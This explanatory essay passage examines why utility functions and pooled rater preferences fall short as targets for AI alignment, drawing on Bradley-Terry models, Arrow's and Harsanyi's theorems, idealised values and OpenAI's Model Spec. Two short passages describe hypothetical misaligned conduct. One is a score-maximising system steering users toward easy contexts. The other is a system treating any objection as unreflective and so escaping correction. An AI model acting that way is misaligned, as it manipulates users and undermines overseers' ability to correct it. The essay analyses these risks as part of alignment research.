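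Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put more weight on failures of completeness. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say that either is better. She isn't indifferent, because then an extra $100 in the second country would make her prefer it, and it wouldn't. Philosophers have tried to show that a trader could exploit incomplete preferences too, but a person can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If a rating screen forces her to answer, her choice might be random, and the two options would then get equal fitted scores.

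Many people also violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais gave an example in 1953. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under the axiom the two choices should match.

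### The closest fit

A defender of utility functions can argue that no data about people is perfectly consistent, and that some utility function always fits it best. This is true if the developer penalises large scores. Without a penalty, a response that wins every comparison would get an infinite score. If someone's preferences are only slightly inconsistent, the best-fitting function will predict nearly all of her choices, and the rest may not matter.

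The contractor's cycle, in which she prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, is the worst case for a Bradley-Terry model. Each reply wins one of its two comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model therefore assigns each of her choices a probability of 50 per cent, even if she would make the same three choices every time.

A developer could instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The order ABC contradicts only her choice of C over A. But BCA and CAB also contradict only one choice each, so the developer would have to pick one of the three arbitrarily. With hundreds of replies, finding such a ranking can take an impractical amount of computing.

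Both repairs give her coherent preferences, but she has endorsed neither. If the developer told her she was indifferent between the three replies, she could point to her three firm choices. Even if a utility function fit her choices perfectly, that wouldn't prove she endorsed it. In an example from Stanford's textbook chapter, the owner of a smart pantry eats Doritos whenever they are available. A utility function that ranks Doritos first would predict this perfectly, yet the owner may wish the pantry would stop offering them.

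### Telling values from mistakes

Someone who eats Doritos may value them, or may be failing to act on what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observing her behaviour can show which is true without further assumptions.

They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. Her reward function gives the value she places on each action in each situation. Her planner, which includes all her reasoning, habits and biases, turns those values into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π completely can predict what she would do in any situation, but cannot work out p and R from π alone, because for any R there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

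A contractor who picks the flattering reply may value kindness and have reasoned correctly. She may value honesty but wrongly expect her friend to see through the praise. Or she may want to hurt her friend but reason so poorly that she picks a reply that won't.

Scientists normally deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that standard, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

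| What she values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She behaves as she does whatever her values are |
| Doing exactly what she does | She always takes the best available action |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | She always takes the worst available action |

Each of these takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she has the opposite values and acts against them.

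The Bradley-Terry model has this mirror image too. A more general version of its formula includes a number β for how reliably the rater picks what she values more:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

If a rater picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, the data fit β = 1 with A's utility 2 higher than B's, but they fit β = −1 with A's utility 2 lower equally well. Developers assume that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to pick the option they value more. This assumption is obviously reasonable, but it doesn't come from the comparisons.

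Watching the person in more situations would not help, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. An AI system also cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include a great many facts like this, along with the exact size of each effect.

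People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They propose finding a small set of these to build into AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one candidate, resource rationality, the view that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer who assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after long thought, and could reject the idea that a contractor always does the opposite of what she wants, since saving effort would not explain such behaviour. This answer is promising, but it accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's point, because resource rationality is itself an assumption about how people reason.

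If an observer asks a contractor what she values, her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and interpreting it requires some view of when people describe themselves accurately. This is a small obstacle in ordinary life, where nobody seriously worries that contractors want the reverse of everything they say.

The harder cases for alignment data are more ordinary, such as raters' tendency to prefer confident answers. Raters may value confidence for its own sake, or they may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. A developer has to decide which, and another 100,000 comparisons of the same kind will not settle the question.

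### What the labels are about

Even a rater who never makes a mistake may not be reporting what she wants. Contractors usually judge whether a reply is good of its kind, such as by how well it follows the user's instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this judgement from a person's preference about her own welfare, and distinguish both from her view of what would be best all things considered. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, though some of them might still think no company should offer one. The average of their answers would measure enjoyment accurately but would be a poor guide to what the company should do.

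Averaging does not cancel errors that many raters share, as with the two wordings of the reactor request. Stanford's chapter gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they get tired. If a system learned from thousands of afternoon prescriptions, the average would reflect the doctors' tiredness as well as their medical judgement. Contractors' labels may also change over a long shift. A developer could check by comparing early and late labels, but would still have to decide which ones to trust.

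### Three raters in a circle

Even if none of these problems arises, and each rater has a complete and transitive ranking that she reports without error, there may still be no collective ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three replies about the novel A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

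The Bradley-Terry fit again gives all three replies the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. It predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair was decided two to one. Three raters who had no opinion and tossed coins would, on average, produce the same scores. Equal scores also leave no difference in reward for reinforcement learning to use, so the language model would keep giving whichever reply its earlier training had made most likely.

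Indifference might be the right answer if all three raters care equally, but their rankings don't show whether they do.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, transitive result.
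- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem means that people's preferences can still be aggregated, but every method fails at least one of the four conditions. The Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, fails the third, and this is why removing the blunt reply could change which of the other two won. According to Stanford's chapter, the Borda count does meet a weaker version of that condition, in which the result may also depend on how many options each person ranks between X and Y.

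Another option is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. Suppose everyone agrees that the replies lie on a line from bluntest to most flattering, in the order C, B, A, and likes a reply less the further it is from her favourite. Majorities then can't form a cycle. In the example, the rater who ranks C, A, B breaks the pattern by putting the middle reply last. Perhaps she thinks someone who decides to tell the truth should tell all of it. If few people think like her, majority voting may work well enough on this question. A single line is less likely to describe everyone's preferences on a question that involves several values.

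Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it also leaves out how strongly people feel. A developer who could measure that strength on a scale comparable between people could add up the measurements.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave the strongest support for adding them up. In the version that alignment researchers use, each person's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the AI system's. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI system. Harsanyi's theorem then shows that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

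U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights w₁ to wₙ do not depend on the outcome x, but the theorem does not determine their values. The weighted sum is surprising because none of the theorem's conditions involves addition. Shirali and colleagues derived a weighted sum from different conditions.

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. He reasoned that someone choosing for a society, with an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members, would maximise their average utility. But equal weights mean nothing until someone puts the utilities on a common scale. Suppose one user values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while another values A at 0 and B at 1. With equal weights, the replies tie. Multiplying the second user's numbers by ten makes B win by 10 to 1 but changes none of her preferences, even those between gambles, so neither user's choices could show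 which scale is right.

A developer could rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. But in the earlier example of the chatbot that advises on university applications, this could give a well-off user's few wasted seconds the same weight as a poorer student's chance of a degree.

People make some comparisons of this kind with confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who would find it inconvenient to wear a mask and another who would become severely ill if he didn't. Almost anyone would give more weight to the illness, but that is a moral judgement about what matters in a life, which utility theory doesn't supply. A developer who gives every label the same weight also makes a moral judgement, perhaps without noticing.

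The theorem's conditions are also open to dispute. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society need not obey the independence axiom. If two patients would benefit equally from a single kidney, the equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether the doctor gives the kidney to the first patient or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

When people care about what others do, even the rule about unanimous preferences can conflict with letting them choose for themselves. Amartya Sen's example from 1970 involves a prude, a libertine and a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each decides what he reads, the libertine reads the book. Yet both would prefer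 the prude to read it instead, so respecting their unanimous preference means overruling the prude about his own reading. Users similarly have preferences about what a chatbot tells other people. Some of these deserve a lot of weight, such as not wanting strangers to learn how to pick one's lock, while others may be mere disapproval.

### Coherent scores and human values

A reward model that averages raters' preferences gives every reply a number. Ranking by number cannot produce a cycle, so the model's rankings would be transitive even if its training labels had been chosen at random. This coherence is therefore no evidence that the function represents what people value.

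Averaging can still be a workable approximation even if it doesn't fully represent people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable for limited jobs such as buying groceries, planning a trip or helping with maths homework. People usually know how they would trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a slightly wrong score can do only limited damage when the system does just one job. RLHF's record supports this, since even InstructGPT pleased contractors who had produced none of its training data.

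A developer can infer much less from that success about a system that acts for someone over months and across every part of her life. Scores learned from one kind of request may not carry over to another. A system that maximised its total score over time would also have an incentive to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that letting the score depend on the context doesn't remove this incentive, because the system can still gain by moving the user into a context where scores are higher.

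### What people would want on reflection

Some alignment researchers accept that people's present preferences are inconsistent and aim for the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. The best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), applies this idea to humanity as a whole. After thinking for an afternoon, the contractor with the three-way cycle might decide that honesty matters more than her friend's nerves, and the cycle would disappear. Idealised values also explain what is wrong with giving people whatever they choose, since someone who enjoys flattery may not want it once she knows it is flattery.

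In the simplest cases, the user lacks a relevant fact. If she asks for a medicine that would make her worse, a system can reasonably act on what she would want if she knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such informed preferences as a partial solution, because people's values also change for reasons other than learning. Someone may take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or adapt to a life of addiction or oppression. Neither the earlier nor the later self is simply better informed, so the system needs another standard for choosing between their preferences.

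In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles and found that participants disagreed about which answers were rational. After the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. Reflection can therefore shift preferences, as the idealisers hope, but the result may depend on which argument a person hears. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the experiment as evidence that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable.

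Different people might still hold different values after reflection. A developer would then need to weigh one person's considered values against another's, which is Harsanyi's problem again. A system that acted on values nobody yet holds would also be hard to correct, because it could treat any objection as a sign that the objector hadn't thought enough.

Contractors cannot report what they would think after years of reflection. A developer can get slightly closer to those views by giving contractors more time, relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and by asking them again later. This costs more per label, but it would at least show which preferences stay the same after an hour's thought.

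### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, even when they are well informed. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People form preferences from richer ideas, such as honesty, humour or health, and the researchers propose modelling this in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. In the novel example, the kind but truthful reply does better on honesty and the flattering reply does better on comfort, but a comparison records only her final decision.

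They want developers to aim for standards that suit a system's role. A good assistant, for example, would help someone understand a choice between two very different careers without pretending to know which is better for her. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help her hurt somebody else. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards, though they need not all have an equal say on every point. Copyright holders might have a veto over copying, and the views of those most exposed to a harm might count for more in judging it.

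The researchers argue that RLHF already works roughly like this. Contractors apply a company's guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harm, so their labels are evidence of what meets those standards. This describes the job more accurately than the hopeful argument, in which contractors reveal their own utility functions.

Negotiation may not avoid the old problems, because standards conflict and somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a small reduction in harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may fail to agree, and suggest that a system could then follow norms that people would hypothetically accept. That brings back much of the difficulty with idealised values. But they are probably right that people can agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. For example, two people who disagree about white lies between friends may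 both insist that a chatbot should not lie to its own user.

### Principles in writing

AI companies already write down many of the standards they want their models to meet. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

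Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the spec. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on its models give directions within those limits, and users direct the work within both. The company does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity independently. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that if the company trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This position comes close to rejecting the whole aim of the hopeful argument, which is for models to maximise a utility function for everybody.

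The document also separates personal tastes from limits that should apply to everyone. A pooled score combines the two, and a reward model trained on anonymous clicks cannot tell them apart. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style advice because the right style depends on the user's language, culture and tastes, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). When a model helps someone compare job offers, it may use her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it. She can also ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model should not slant its answer merely to please her.

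Written values still have to be weighed against each other. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi approves of all five but notes that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. In the case of the novel, OpenAI's honesty principle forbids the model to lie to the user but doesn't settle whether the user should lie to her friend. Care for the friend might favour either the comforting reply or the truthful one, and respect for the user's agency might favour explaining both and letting her decide.

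A few people at one company also write the document. To check it against wider opinion, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Agreement on general principles is weak evidence that people agree on what to do when those principles conflict. Still, using many people's judgements to revise a document may be better than averaging them into a reward, because anyone can read and criticise the document.

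Principles don't remove the need for scores. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Training them to do so by reinforcement learning still requires a person or another model to score how well each reply complies. Because those scores measure compliance with a published rule, a person who dislikes the result can at least find the sentence in the Spec she disagrees with.
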